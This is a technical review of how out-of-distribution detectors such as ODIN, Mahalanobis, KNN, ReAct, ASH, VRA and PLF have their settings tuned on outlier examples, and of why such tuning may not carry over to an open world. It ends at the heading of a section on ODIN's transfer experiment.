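# Tuning out-of-distribution detectors on outlier examples, and why this fails in an open world

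## Out-of-distribution detection and the settings a detector needs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that are unlike its training data. A detector scores each input and flags it if the score is too low. Most detectors also have settings that somebody must choose, usually by gathering some unfamiliar examples and keeping the values that flag them best. But settings that suit the gathered examples may work badly on the other unfamiliar inputs that a deployed system meets. Researchers have proposed many detectors, but Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that the choice of settings has had little systematic attention.

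Out-of-distribution detection is also studied under the names anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, find that these fields grew up separately although they share most of their ideas. Open-set recognition is the closest to out-of-distribution detection. Researchers in that field usually train a model on some classes of a dataset and test it on all of them.

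### A classifier that cannot decline

Take an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, among them airplane, bird and truck, and show it an apple. The right answer is not on its list. The network computes one number for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

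$$S_i(x) = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp f_j(x)}$$

The classifier then returns the class with the largest share. Since the shares must add up to one, it has to label the apple as an airplane, a bird or one of the other eight classes. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that softmax cannot, by construction, return "none of the known classes".

The exponential in the softmax exaggerates differences between logits, so the apple is unlikely to get a tenth of the probability in every class. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the first class gets 94% of the probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned it to some digit with an average probability of 91%. The output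 of such a classifier doesn't warn the user that the classification is wrong.

In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues concluded that a recogniser working among unfamiliar objects must be able to output "unknown" as well as name a class. They illustrate this with a support vector machine, a classifier that divides the space of inputs with a plane. Training puts the dogs on one side and the frogs and birds on the other. The classifier then labels everything on the dogs' side a dog, including a raccoon that lies far from every dog in the training set, because there were no training examples in that region to limit how far the label extends.

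Engineers have long built classifiers with a reject option, but mostly to handle uncertain inputs rather than unknown ones, a distinction that Boult and colleagues draw in *Learning and the Unknown*. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) explains that the traditional reject option lets a classifier decline when its confidence is low, but assumes that every input belongs to a known class. A blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog is uncertain. An apple shown to an animal classifier is unknown, and the classifier may be quite sure that it is a bird.

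### Scores, thresholds and hyperparameters

The training data comes from a distribution $P$. An *in-distribution* input also comes from $P$, while an *outlier*, or *out-of-distribution* input, comes from some other distribution $Q$. The detector computes a *score* $s(x)$ for each input $x$, and a higher score means that the input is more likely in-distribution. It accepts the input if $s(x) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a *threshold*, and flags it otherwise. A *post-hoc* detector computes its score from an already trained model without changing the model.

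Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, $\max_i S_i(x)$. A detector needs only the order of the scores, so this one can work even though their classifier assigned noise a probability of 91%. That probability is useless as a measure of confidence, but it may still be lower than what most real digits receive. Outliers tend to get lower maxima than familiar inputs, and later papers still use this score as the baseline for new detectors.

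The separation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is never clean. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) shows pictures of clothing to a model trained on handwritten digits and finds that the model is very certain about some of the clothing but not very certain about some of the digits.

A *hyperparameter*, or setting, is a quantity in the detector that somebody chooses by trying values. Temperature is a good example. Divide every logit by a positive number $T$ before applying softmax, and the score becomes

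$$s_T(x) = \max_i \frac{\exp(f_i(x)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x)/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the baseline. At $T = 2$ the logits 4, 1 and 0 give 74% instead of 94%. Raising the temperature lowers the scores of both familiar inputs and outliers, but by different amounts, so with three or more classes it can change their order. We can't tell from the formula whether the new order is better. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) built the detector ODIN on the softmax score in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, and temperature is one of its settings. Other detectors clip the network's internal activations at a level that somebody has to choose.

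### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a detector works. If one input in a hundred is an outlier, a detector that accepts every input is right 99% of the time. Most papers report two other measures.

*FPR95* is the share of outliers that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. Some papers instead report 100% minus this figure and call it TNR at 95% TPR. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a single threshold. The curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of outliers accepted at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random outlier, with ties counting half. A perfect detector scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%.

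Suppose that six in-distribution images and four outliers get these scores under two settings of the same detector:

| | In-distribution scores | Outlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.82, 0.61 | 0.93, 0.72, 0.55, 0.40 |
| Setting B | 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66 | 0.69, 0.52, 0.45, 0.30 |

Accepting at least 95% of six familiar images means accepting all six, so the threshold under setting A is their lowest score, 0.61. Two of the four outliers, at 0.93 and 0.72, score above it, so FPR95 is 50%. AUROC is the fraction of the 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a familiar image and an outlier in which the familiar image scores higher. Four familiar images score higher than the outlier at 0.93, five score higher than the one at 0.72, and all six score higher than each of the other two, so AUROC is 21/24, or 87.5%. Under setting B, the threshold is 0.66 and one outlier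 scores above it, so FPR95 is 25%. AUROC is 23/24, or about 96%.

In both rows, the threshold is the score that 95% of in-distribution inputs reach, so setting it requires no outliers. Comparing A with B does require them, because neither FPR95 nor AUROC can be computed without outliers. The conclusion that B is better also depends on these four outliers in particular. With four others that score 0.60, 0.52, 0.41 and 0.35 under A and 0.77, 0.68, 0.50 and 0.33 under B, A has an FPR95 of zero and B has one of 50%.

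The threshold can be set without outliers only if in-distribution inputs count as the positive class, and papers differ on this convention. Liang and colleagues use it, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), and the definition above follows it. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, counts outliers as positive. Its threshold catches 95% of the anomalous scores, so choosing it requires outliers, and its FPR95 is the share of normal scores that set off a false alarm. For setting A in the table, that share is two in six, or 33%, compared with 50% under the other convention. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) also count outliers as positive in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering some forty methods for images. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, so it is safer to compare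 across papers.

### The tuning problem

Tuning can now be stated exactly. Let $d_\phi$ be a detector with settings $\phi$ on a trained model $f$. Let $D_{\text{in}}$ be a validation set of in-distribution inputs, and let $D_{\text{out}}$ be an *outlier tuning set*, that is, outlier examples that the designer uses before deployment to choose the settings. Let $L$ be a loss such as FPR95 or the negative of AUROC. The designer picks

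$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \; L(d_\phi;\, f,\, D_{\text{in}},\, D_{\text{out}})$$

Mondal and colleagues formulate the problem in much this way. The search itself is easy when there are one or two settings, because trying a grid of values is enough.

The designer wants a low loss on inputs that arrive later. Researchers estimate this loss with *test outliers*, which are used only to measure the finished detector. In the formula, $D_{\text{out}}$ stands in for both the later outliers and the test outliers, and there is a theoretical reason to worry about this substitution. Suppose the in-distribution inputs have density $p(x)$ and the outliers have density $q(x)$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on deciding between two hypotheses, no score trades off the two kinds of error better than the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues,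 2026) states the result for detectors, with the ratio inverted because its scores rise with unfamiliarity. The ideal score therefore depends on $q$ and may change if the outliers change. Minimising $L$ over a tuning set finds the settings that come closest to the ideal for one particular $q$. Those settings may also work well for many other outliers, but the lemma does not guarantee this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

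### Three uses of outlier examples

Designers use outlier examples in three ways, which are easy to confuse. The formula describes choosing hyperparameters, which relies least on the examples. They affect the system only through the values chosen for settings such as a temperature or a clipping level.

Designers can also use outliers to fit a small detector on top of the model. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average at each layer of a network, then takes a weighted sum across layers. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, explain that the original method obtained these weights by regression on a small set containing both familiar inputs and outliers. They call the weights hyperparameters, so fitting them could also be called tuning. But with a weight for every layer, the detector can adapt more closely to the outliers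 in that set than it could with a single temperature.

The most demanding use of outlier examples is to train the model itself on them, as Outlier Exposure does. Dhamija and colleagues use another version of this method. For an ordinary training image of class $c$, their loss is the usual $-\log S_c(x)$, where $S_c(x)$ is the probability the network gives class $c$. For an outlier, the loss is $-\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \log S_c(x)$, which is smallest when each of the $C$ classes gets the same probability, $1/C$, so the network learns to spread its probability evenly for outliers.

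A fair test of the finished detector needs examples that were not used for any of these jobs. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep separate pools of outliers for tuning, training and testing, with no classes in common. In their first version, the training and test classes overlapped, which they admit silently turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

### Kinds of outlier and the open world

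Most of the evidence comes from experiments on a few image collections. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and TinyImageNet is a smaller version with 200 classes. LSUN contains ten types of scenes, and SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street. The same collection may be in-distribution in one experiment and serve as the outliers in another.

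*Near* outliers closely resemble the training data, while *far* outliers plainly differ from it. For a CIFAR-10 model, Zhang and colleagues class CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near and SVHN as far. The maximum softmax probability reaches an average AUROC of 88% on their near sets and 91% on their far sets. For an ImageNet model, the figures are 76% and 85%. Near outliers are also harder to detect in text. When Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper prose, the same score detected words from tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but words from weblogs, which are closer to newspapers in style, with only 61%.

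The labels "near" and "far" deserve some caution. On CIFAR-100, the baseline did slightly worse on the far outliers (78%) than on the near ones (80%). For ImageNet, where the classes are too varied to sort by meaning, Zhang and colleagues separated near sets from far ones by how well detectors already performed on them, so it is unsurprising that the near sets are harder.

The kind of outlier can also affect which detector scores best. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for ImageNet models on SSB-hard, a near set, and Textures, a far one. On SSB-hard, the softmax baseline has an AUROC of 72%, and a more elaborate detector called ViM has 66%. On Textures, ViM reaches 98% and the baseline 82%. Choosing between the two detectors using only one of these sets would therefore select the worse detector for the other set.

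Hsu and colleagues distinguish new classes, which they call semantic shift, from new styles of known classes, such as a cartoon or sketch of something the model knows from photographs. They count both as out-of-distribution. Zhang and colleagues disagree about new styles. They consider a blurry dog still a dog, and the part of their benchmark that includes such images penalizes a detector for flagging them. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects tuning. A designer will select settings that reject sketches of dogs if the sketches are in the outlier tuning set, and settings that accept them if they are in the in-distribution validation set.

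So far the outliers have all come from datasets that somebody could name. Scheirer and colleagues wanted a measure of how far a real problem departs from this, and proposed

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

where the target classes are those the system is meant to identify. A model that learns ten classes in order to identify those ten, and then meets twenty, faces an openness of 18%. If it meets a thousand, the figure is 86%. For almost any unconstrained problem in the real world, they argue, it can approach 100%.

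*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) extended the idea to an *open world*, a deployment in which inputs of kinds that the designers did not foresee can arrive. Bendale and Boult ask that a system flag such inputs, have people label them, and add the new classes to those it knows. They also prove that if the score falls with distance from the training data, a threshold can make the system accept only inputs near that data. Thresholding the outputs of a convolutional network, the kind used in most of these image experiments, has no such guarantee. Even where the guarantee holds, the threshold that removes all the risk may leave a system that recognises almost nothing beyond its training examples.

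Dhamija and colleagues divide the classes outside a model's list into *known unknowns*, of which the designers have examples, and *unknown unknowns*, which appear only once the system is in use. There are infinitely many possible classes and any collection is finite, so unknown unknowns always outnumber known unknowns. An outlier tuning set, however large, contains only known unknowns. Dhamija and colleagues also show that a network trained on known unknowns can still fail on unknown unknowns. Their network learned to recognise handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as an extra background class meant to represent everything else. They then showed it characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Most fell among the letters, as intended, but many fell among the digits, and the network gave some of these a high probability of being a digit.

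## How existing detectors use outlier examples to choose their settings

ODIN has two settings besides its threshold, and Liang and colleagues describe in detail how they chose them. Later detectors have from one to seven settings.

### How ODIN scores an image

ODIN slightly alters the image, divides the logits by a temperature $T$, and uses the maximum softmax probability as its score.

Changing the temperature can make a familiar image score higher than an outlier. Take a classifier for dogs, cats and trucks. A photograph of a dog gets logits of 10, 7 and 0, because dogs look more like cats than trucks. An outlier gets 8, 4 and 4. At $T = 1$ the outlier scores 96.5% and the dog 95.3%, so no threshold can accept the dog and reject the outlier. At $T = 10$ the dog scores 47% and the outlier 43%, so any threshold between those scores separates them.

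Liang and colleagues explain this with an approximation. Let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the largest logit and the logit of another class $i$. When $T$ is large and there are $C$ classes, the score is about

$$\frac{1}{C - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \Delta_i + \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$$

If $U_1$ is the average gap and $U_2$ the average squared gap, the score rises with $U_1 - U_2/(2T)$. For the dog, the gaps are 3 and 10, so $U_1$ is 6.5 and $U_2$ is 54.5. For the outlier, both gaps are 4, so $U_1$ is 4 and $U_2$ is 16. The dog's larger average gap raises its score, but its uneven gaps make $U_2$ much larger, which lowers the score. Raising $T$ shrinks the effect of $U_2$. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. CIFAR-10 photographs tended to have larger average gaps than outliers and, among images with the same average gap, larger squared gaps. The benefit of raising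 $T$ levels off above about 100, and they prove that the detection error approaches a constant as $T$ grows. At $T = 1000$, ODIN without its second step ranks images almost entirely by the average gap.

The second step moves every pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x; T)\big)$$

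Here $\hat{y}$ is the class with the largest probability, and the gradient $\nabla_x$ lists how fast the log of that probability changes with each pixel value. The detector runs the image through the network, computes the gradient, shifts the pixels, and runs the altered image through the network again. The ODIN score is the softmax score of the altered image at temperature $T$, which the detector compares with its threshold. Attackers use nearly the same calculation to fool classifiers, but they lower the probability of the correct class.

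This step also raises the scores of outliers, so it helps only if it raises those of familiar images more. The log of the score rises by approximately $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. Suppose a familiar image and an outlier both score 0.50 at $T = 1$, and these sums are 200 and 100. With $\varepsilon = 0.0014$, the logs rise by 0.28 and 0.14, and the scores become about 0.66 and 0.58. Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images do tend to have larger gradients than outliers with the same softmax score. But if $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse. Useful values of $\varepsilon$ are tiny, since for pixel values between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.0014 is about a third of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

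### How Liang and colleagues chose the settings

To choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$, Liang and colleagues randomly held out 1,000 images from each outlier dataset. They tried all 210 combinations of ten temperatures (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1000) and 21 evenly spaced perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.004. They chose the combination with the lowest FPR95 on the held-out images and tested it on the rest of the same dataset. They also varied the number of held-out images between 200 and 2,000, and found that the results were stable above about 1,000.

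They repeated the search for every outlier dataset. The table shows the perturbation sizes the search selected for DenseNet and Wide ResNet, two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the FPR95 for DenseNet. A "cropped" dataset consists of small patches cut from larger pictures, and a "resized" one consists of whole pictures shrunk to CIFAR size. iSUN is another collection of photographed scenes.

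| Outliers | $\varepsilon$ for DenseNet | $\varepsilon$ for Wide ResNet | Softmax baseline, FPR95 (DenseNet) | ODIN, FPR95 (DenseNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.0014 | 0.0005 | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.0014 | 0.0011 | 40.8% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 0 | 0 | 39.3% | 8.7% |
| LSUN, resized | 0.0014 | 0.0006 | 33.6% | 3.8% |
| iSUN | 0.0014 | 0.0008 | 37.2% | 6.3% |
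| Uniform noise | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 12.3% | 0.0% |

The winning temperature was 1000 in every case. For DenseNet, the winning perturbation was 0.0014 for six of the datasets and 0 for cropped LSUN, which means that the detector for cropped LSUN skips the second step altogether. The last column therefore reports on two detectors. For Wide ResNet, the seven datasets produced six different values of $\varepsilon$, so the seven published scores for that network belong to six detectors. (Some of those values, such as 0.0005, are not among the 21 sizes that the paper lists, so the search for that network must have been finer.)

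A deployed detector can't use a different $\varepsilon$ for each collection of outliers, because it has to score each image without knowing which collection the image resembles. Each figure in the last column therefore measures only how well ODIN works if the designer already has 1,000 examples of exactly the kind of outlier that will arrive. Liang and colleagues also tested settings tuned on one dataset on the others, and judged the choice of tuning outliers to be unimportant.

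The best settings also depend on what the network has learned. With DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the best perturbation for cropped LSUN went from the smallest among the seven outlier sets to the largest, 0.0038, and the best temperature for the two kinds of noise fell from 1000 to 1. Another experiment used 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes to train DenseNet and the other 20 as outliers. These outliers were so close to the training data that no setting on the grid helped much. The search picked a temperature of 1 and a perturbation of 0.0002, which is almost the plain softmax score, and FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

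ODIN's headline result in 2017 was a drop in FPR95 from the softmax baseline's 34.7% to 4.3% on cropped TinyImageNet. That result is now mainly of historical interest. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) tested ODIN on a network trained on ImageNet and found an average FPR95 of 56%, against 67% for the softmax baseline.

### The Mahalanobis detector

ODIN uses only the network's output, while the detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses the layers before it. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations, and images of the same class tend to have similar activations. An image whose activations are far from those of every class is probably an outlier.

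The detector first needs a summary of the training data. At layer $\ell$, let $h_\ell(x)$ be the activations for image $x$. For each class $c$, the designer averages the activations of the training images in that class to get a mean $\mu_{\ell,c}$. The designer also computes one covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$, which records how much the activations vary around their class means and which of them vary together. All the classes share this matrix. The score at the layer is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

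$$M_\ell(x) = \max_c \; -\big(h_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)^\top \Sigma_\ell^{-1} \big(h_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)$$

Mahalanobis distance, unlike ordinary distance, accounts for the usual spread of the activations. Suppose a layer has two activations that vary independently, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. An image 3 units from the class mean in the first activation has a squared distance of $(3/3)^2 = 1$, which is typical, while an image 3 units away in the second has a squared distance of $(3/0.5)^2 = 36$.

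The shared covariance matrix has a theoretical justification. If the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all the classes have the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues inferred that the activations of a network trained with softmax might be roughly Gaussian too. They checked this by classifying images by the nearest class mean, which was about as accurate as the original softmax output. This result gives the idea some support but doesn't establish that the distributions are Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, later ran a statistical test of normality on a network's activations, which failed the test.

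So far the detector has used only training data. It then adds two steps that have settings. The first is a perturbation like ODIN's, which moves the image towards the nearest class mean by an amount $\varepsilon$. The second combines the scores from several layers:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell \, M_\ell(x)$$

Lee and colleagues obtained the weights $\alpha_\ell$ by logistic regression. They labelled in-distribution images as positive and outliers as negative, computed $M_\ell$ for each image at each layer, and fitted the weights so that

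$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-b - \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)\big)}$$

came out close to one for the familiar images and close to zero for the outliers, where $b$ is a constant that they fitted along with the weights. A layer that doesn't help to separate the two groups gets a weight near zero. Which layers help depends on the outliers. For LSUN and TinyImageNet, Lee and colleagues often found better separation in early layers, which respond to simple visual features, than in the final one. The weights therefore record where in the network one particular set of outliers looks unusual.

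As in the ODIN experiments, the tuning outliers came from the same datasets as the test outliers. For each pair of in-distribution and outlier datasets, Lee and colleagues set aside 1,000 images and used them both to fit the weights and to choose the other settings. They used two networks and three training datasets, and paired each training dataset with three outlier datasets, so the main results come from 18 separately tuned detectors.

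They tested each component on a ResNet (a common convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as outliers. Converted to FPR95, the results were 68% for the softmax baseline and 13% for ODIN. The Mahalanobis distance at the final layer alone gave 45%. Adding the perturbation lowered this to 8%, adding the layer weights instead lowered it to 9%, and adding both lowered it to 4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the two added steps, which they tuned on SVHN images. The comparison doesn't isolate what the outlier examples contributed, because early layers hold useful information that other weights might also have used.

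Lee and colleagues remark that tuning on outliers is "often impossible" because nobody knows them in advance, and they also report results for settings tuned on artificially perturbed images. When Sun, Guo and Li tried the Mahalanobis detector on a ResNet trained on ImageNet, its FPR95 ranged from 56% on pictures of textures to over 98% on two collections of scenes. The average was 87%, worse than the softmax baseline. They suggest that the Gaussian distributions are harder to estimate with 1,000 classes.

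### KNN and the number of neighbours

KNN, short for *k* nearest neighbours, does without the Gaussian assumption and without layer weights. Sun, Ming and colleagues take the activations at the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits, and scale each list to length one. They store the scaled lists for all the training images. For a new image $x$ with scaled activations $z$, they sort the stored lists by their distance from $z$ and use the $k$-th closest, $z_{(k)}$:

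$$s(x) = -\,\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

An image in a crowded region of the training data has its $k$-th neighbour close by and gets a high score.

The only setting is $k$. If $k$ is 1, a single odd training image can make every outlier near it look familiar. If $k$ is very large, the $k$-th neighbour of an ordinary image may belong to another class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so this is certain to happen once $k$ exceeds 500. Sun, Ming and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, following a validation method from a 2019 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. With $k = 50$ and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detector had an average FPR95 of 29% on five outlier datasets, compared with 38% for both the Mahalanobis detector and ODIN.

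Sun, Ming and colleagues call their method "OOD-agnostic", but they mean its threshold, not the choice of $k$.

### ReAct and the clipping level

The remaining detectors change the activations of the penultimate layer and then compute a score from the resulting logits. They usually use the *energy score*,

$$E(x) = \log \sum_j \exp f_j(x)$$

which is close to the largest logit when that logit stands well above the others. In this form it has no settings.

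Sun, Guo and Li noticed that outliers often produce a few very large activations in a network trained on ImageNet, while the activations of familiar images stay in a narrower range. A few large activations are enough to produce a large logit and therefore a high score. ReAct limits their influence by replacing each activation $h_i$ with $\min(h_i, c)$, where $c$ is the clipping level.

An invented network with four activations and two classes shows why the clipping level $c$ matters. Its logits are $f_1 = 2(h_1 + h_2)$ and $f_2 = 2(h_3 + h_4)$. An outlier has activations (0.4, 3.0, 0.5, 0.4), one of them very large. Without clipping, its logits are 6.8 and 1.8. Clipping at $c = 1$ reduces the 3.0 to 1.0, so the logits become 2.8 and 1.8. Clipping at $c = 0.5$ reduces it to 0.5, and both logits are 1.8. A familiar image, for comparison, has activations (0.9, 1.0, 0.1, 0.0).

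| Clipping level | Outlier after clipping | Energy of the outlier | Familiar image after clipping | Energy of the familiar image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4, 3.0, 0.5, 0.4 | 6.81 | 0.9, 1.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 3.83 |
| $c = 1$ | 0.4, 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 | 3.11 | 0.9, 1.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 3.83 |
| $c = 0.5$ | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 2.49 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.0 | 2.15 |

Without clipping, the outlier scores much higher than the familiar image. Clipping at 1 reduces the outlier's large activation and leaves the familiar image unchanged, so the familiar image scores higher. Clipping at 0.5 also reduces the two activations that made the familiar image recognisable, so the outlier scores higher again.

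The choice of clipping level $c$ also matters in a real network. Sun, Guo and Li set $c$ by a percentile: at the 90th percentile, 90% of the activations produced by in-distribution images lie below $c$. For their ImageNet network, this gave $c = 1.00$ and an average FPR95 of 31% on four outlier datasets, compared with 58% without clipping. At the 99th percentile ($c = 2.25$), FPR95 was 45%. At the 65th ($c = 0.50$), it was 75%, worse than not using ReAct at all. Computing the percentiles requires only in-distribution data, but Sun, Guo and Li chose the 90th from seven candidates because it gave the lowest FPR95 on images of random Gaussian noise.

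### ASH, VRA and PLF

ReAct cuts the large activations. ASH removes the small ones. It sets the lowest $p$ percent of an image's activations to zero, and $p$ is its only setting. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) offers three variants, which differ in what happens to the activations that survive. ASH-P leaves them alone. ASH-B gives them all the same value. ASH-S multiplies them by a factor that Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write as

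$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{sum of all activations}}{\text{sum of the surviving activations}}\right)$$

With $p = 50$, ASH would keep only the activations 3.0 and 0.5 of the outlier in the example above. ASH computes its cut-off separately for each image, so it removes half of the activations whether they are large or small compared with those in the training data. ReAct computes its level $c$ from the training data and uses the same level for every image.

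In the version that Mondal and colleagues describe, VRA sets activations below a lower level $\alpha$ to zero, reduces those above an upper level $\beta$ to $\beta$, and adds a constant $\gamma$ to those in between. The designer has to choose all three settings. With $\alpha = 0.45$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the outlier's activations of 0.4, 3.0, 0.5 and 0.4 become 0, 1.0, 0.7 and 0. Kim and colleagues test a version without $\gamma$, which leaves two settings.

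PLF, which Mondal and two co-authors proposed in 2025, also lets the designer choose the function's shape. It passes each activation through a function made of three straight pieces. Of its seven settings, two fix where the pieces meet, two fix slopes, and three fix heights. One of the slopes can be negative, so a large activation may come out smaller than a moderate one. ReAct's function, a rising line followed by a flat one, is a simple case of the same idea.

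Extra settings make a detector more flexible but harder to tune. With ten candidate values per setting, trying every combination takes 10 trials for ReAct, 1,000 for VRA and ten million for PLF. Mondal and colleagues therefore use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of earlier trials to choose which values to try next. The added flexibility also makes it easier for a detector to fit peculiarities of the tuning outliers, which Mondal and colleagues suspect happens with VRA and PLF when those outliers are artificial.

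### Which outliers the designers used

Papers on post-hoc detectors often stress that their methods require no outlier data. Sun, Guo and Li write that all the methods they compare use a model trained on in-distribution data only, "without using any auxiliary outlier data". This is true of the training, but outliers can still be used to choose a method's settings, as they were for ODIN, one of the methods in that comparison.

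Kim and colleagues (2026) still use outliers to choose settings, although they emphasise that their detector needs no access to training data. The detector multiplies an image's activations by a factor that shrinks when many of them count against the predicted class, and it has two settings, a percentile and a strength. They tried 80 combinations and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation images from OpenOOD v1.5, which include outliers. They tuned the competing detectors on the same images, which makes the comparison fairer. The chosen strength ranged from 3 to 12 across ten networks trained on ImageNet. It was 12, the largest value they tried, for four of the networks, so a wider search might have found a better setting.

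In their results, tuning did not make VRA work on ViT, a network built on the transformer architecture. VRA relies on activations being zero or positive, as they are in the ResNets above, but many of ViT's activations are negative. Even with the best settings in the search, VRA had an average AUROC of 41% on ViT, which is worse than guessing.

The search by Kim and colleagues picked the 95th percentile for ReAct on a ResNet trained on ImageNet, whereas Sun, Guo and Li had used noise to pick the 90th. On the four outlier datasets that Sun, Guo and Li used for testing, the 95th percentile gives an FPR95 of 35%, compared with 31% for the 90th. The difference is modest, but ReAct has only one setting.

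The table lists each detector's settings and the examples used to choose them. For ASH and PLF, these examples are the tuning sets from the benchmark comparison that Mondal and colleagues report. The sets are TinyImageNet images for models trained on CIFAR and OpenImage-O images for models trained on ImageNet. Some of the benchmark's test outliers also come from these two collections, although Zhang and colleagues keep the tuning and test images separate.

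| Detector | Settings besides the threshold | Examples used to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Temperature, perturbation size | 1,000 images from each test outlier dataset |
| Mahalanobis | Perturbation size, one weight per layer | In-distribution images and outliers from each pair of datasets tested |
| KNN | Number of neighbours | Validation method of Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) |
| ReAct | Clipping level | Gaussian noise images |
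| ASH | Share of activations removed | TinyImageNet or OpenImage-O images, in the benchmark |
| VRA | Lower level, upper level, amount added | Gaussian noise images, for ImageNet models |
| PLF | Two meeting points, two slopes, three heights | TinyImageNet or OpenImage-O images, in the benchmark |

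## The case for tuning on a held-out outlier set

A designer who doesn't tune a detector's settings on outliers must either guess them or copy them from a paper, where they were probably tuned on outliers. Supporters of tuning argue that a few hundred outliers are a better guide than either, even if they differ from the inputs the system will receive later.

### Small searches and plentiful outliers

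The usual worry about tuning is overfitting, which here means finding values that suit the particular images in the tuning set by luck. With one or two settings the danger is small, and statistics puts a limit on it. Suppose a designer compares $K$ combinations of settings on $n$ tuning outliers, with a fixed threshold for each combination. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, there is at least a 95% chance that every measured FPR95 lies within

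$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40K)}{2n}}$$

of its true value for outliers from the same source. The search for ODIN's settings had 210 combinations and 1,000 outliers, which gives a margin of 6.7 percentage points. That is a worst case, and the usual error is smaller. Because $K$ appears only inside a logarithm, even the ten million combinations in a full grid for PLF would raise the margin only to 10 points.

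The inequality applies only to outliers from the same source as the tuning images. It limits the effect of chance in drawing those images, but it gives no assurance about outliers of another kind, however many tuning images there are.

Outliers are also easy to get, at least for images and text. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) starts from the observation that images and text are available in enormous quantities. Somebody building a bird species classifier can collect photographs of furniture and street scenes in an afternoon. These don't have to match the inputs that will arrive later, as long as the detector's performance on them ranks the candidate settings in roughly the right order.

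Tuning also ensures that a detector does no worse than the baseline on the tuning outliers, provided the candidate settings include values that switch the method off. For ODIN, these values are $T = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, which give the plain softmax score. Experiments are needed to show whether the chosen settings also beat the softmax baseline on other outliers.

### ODIN's transfer experiment

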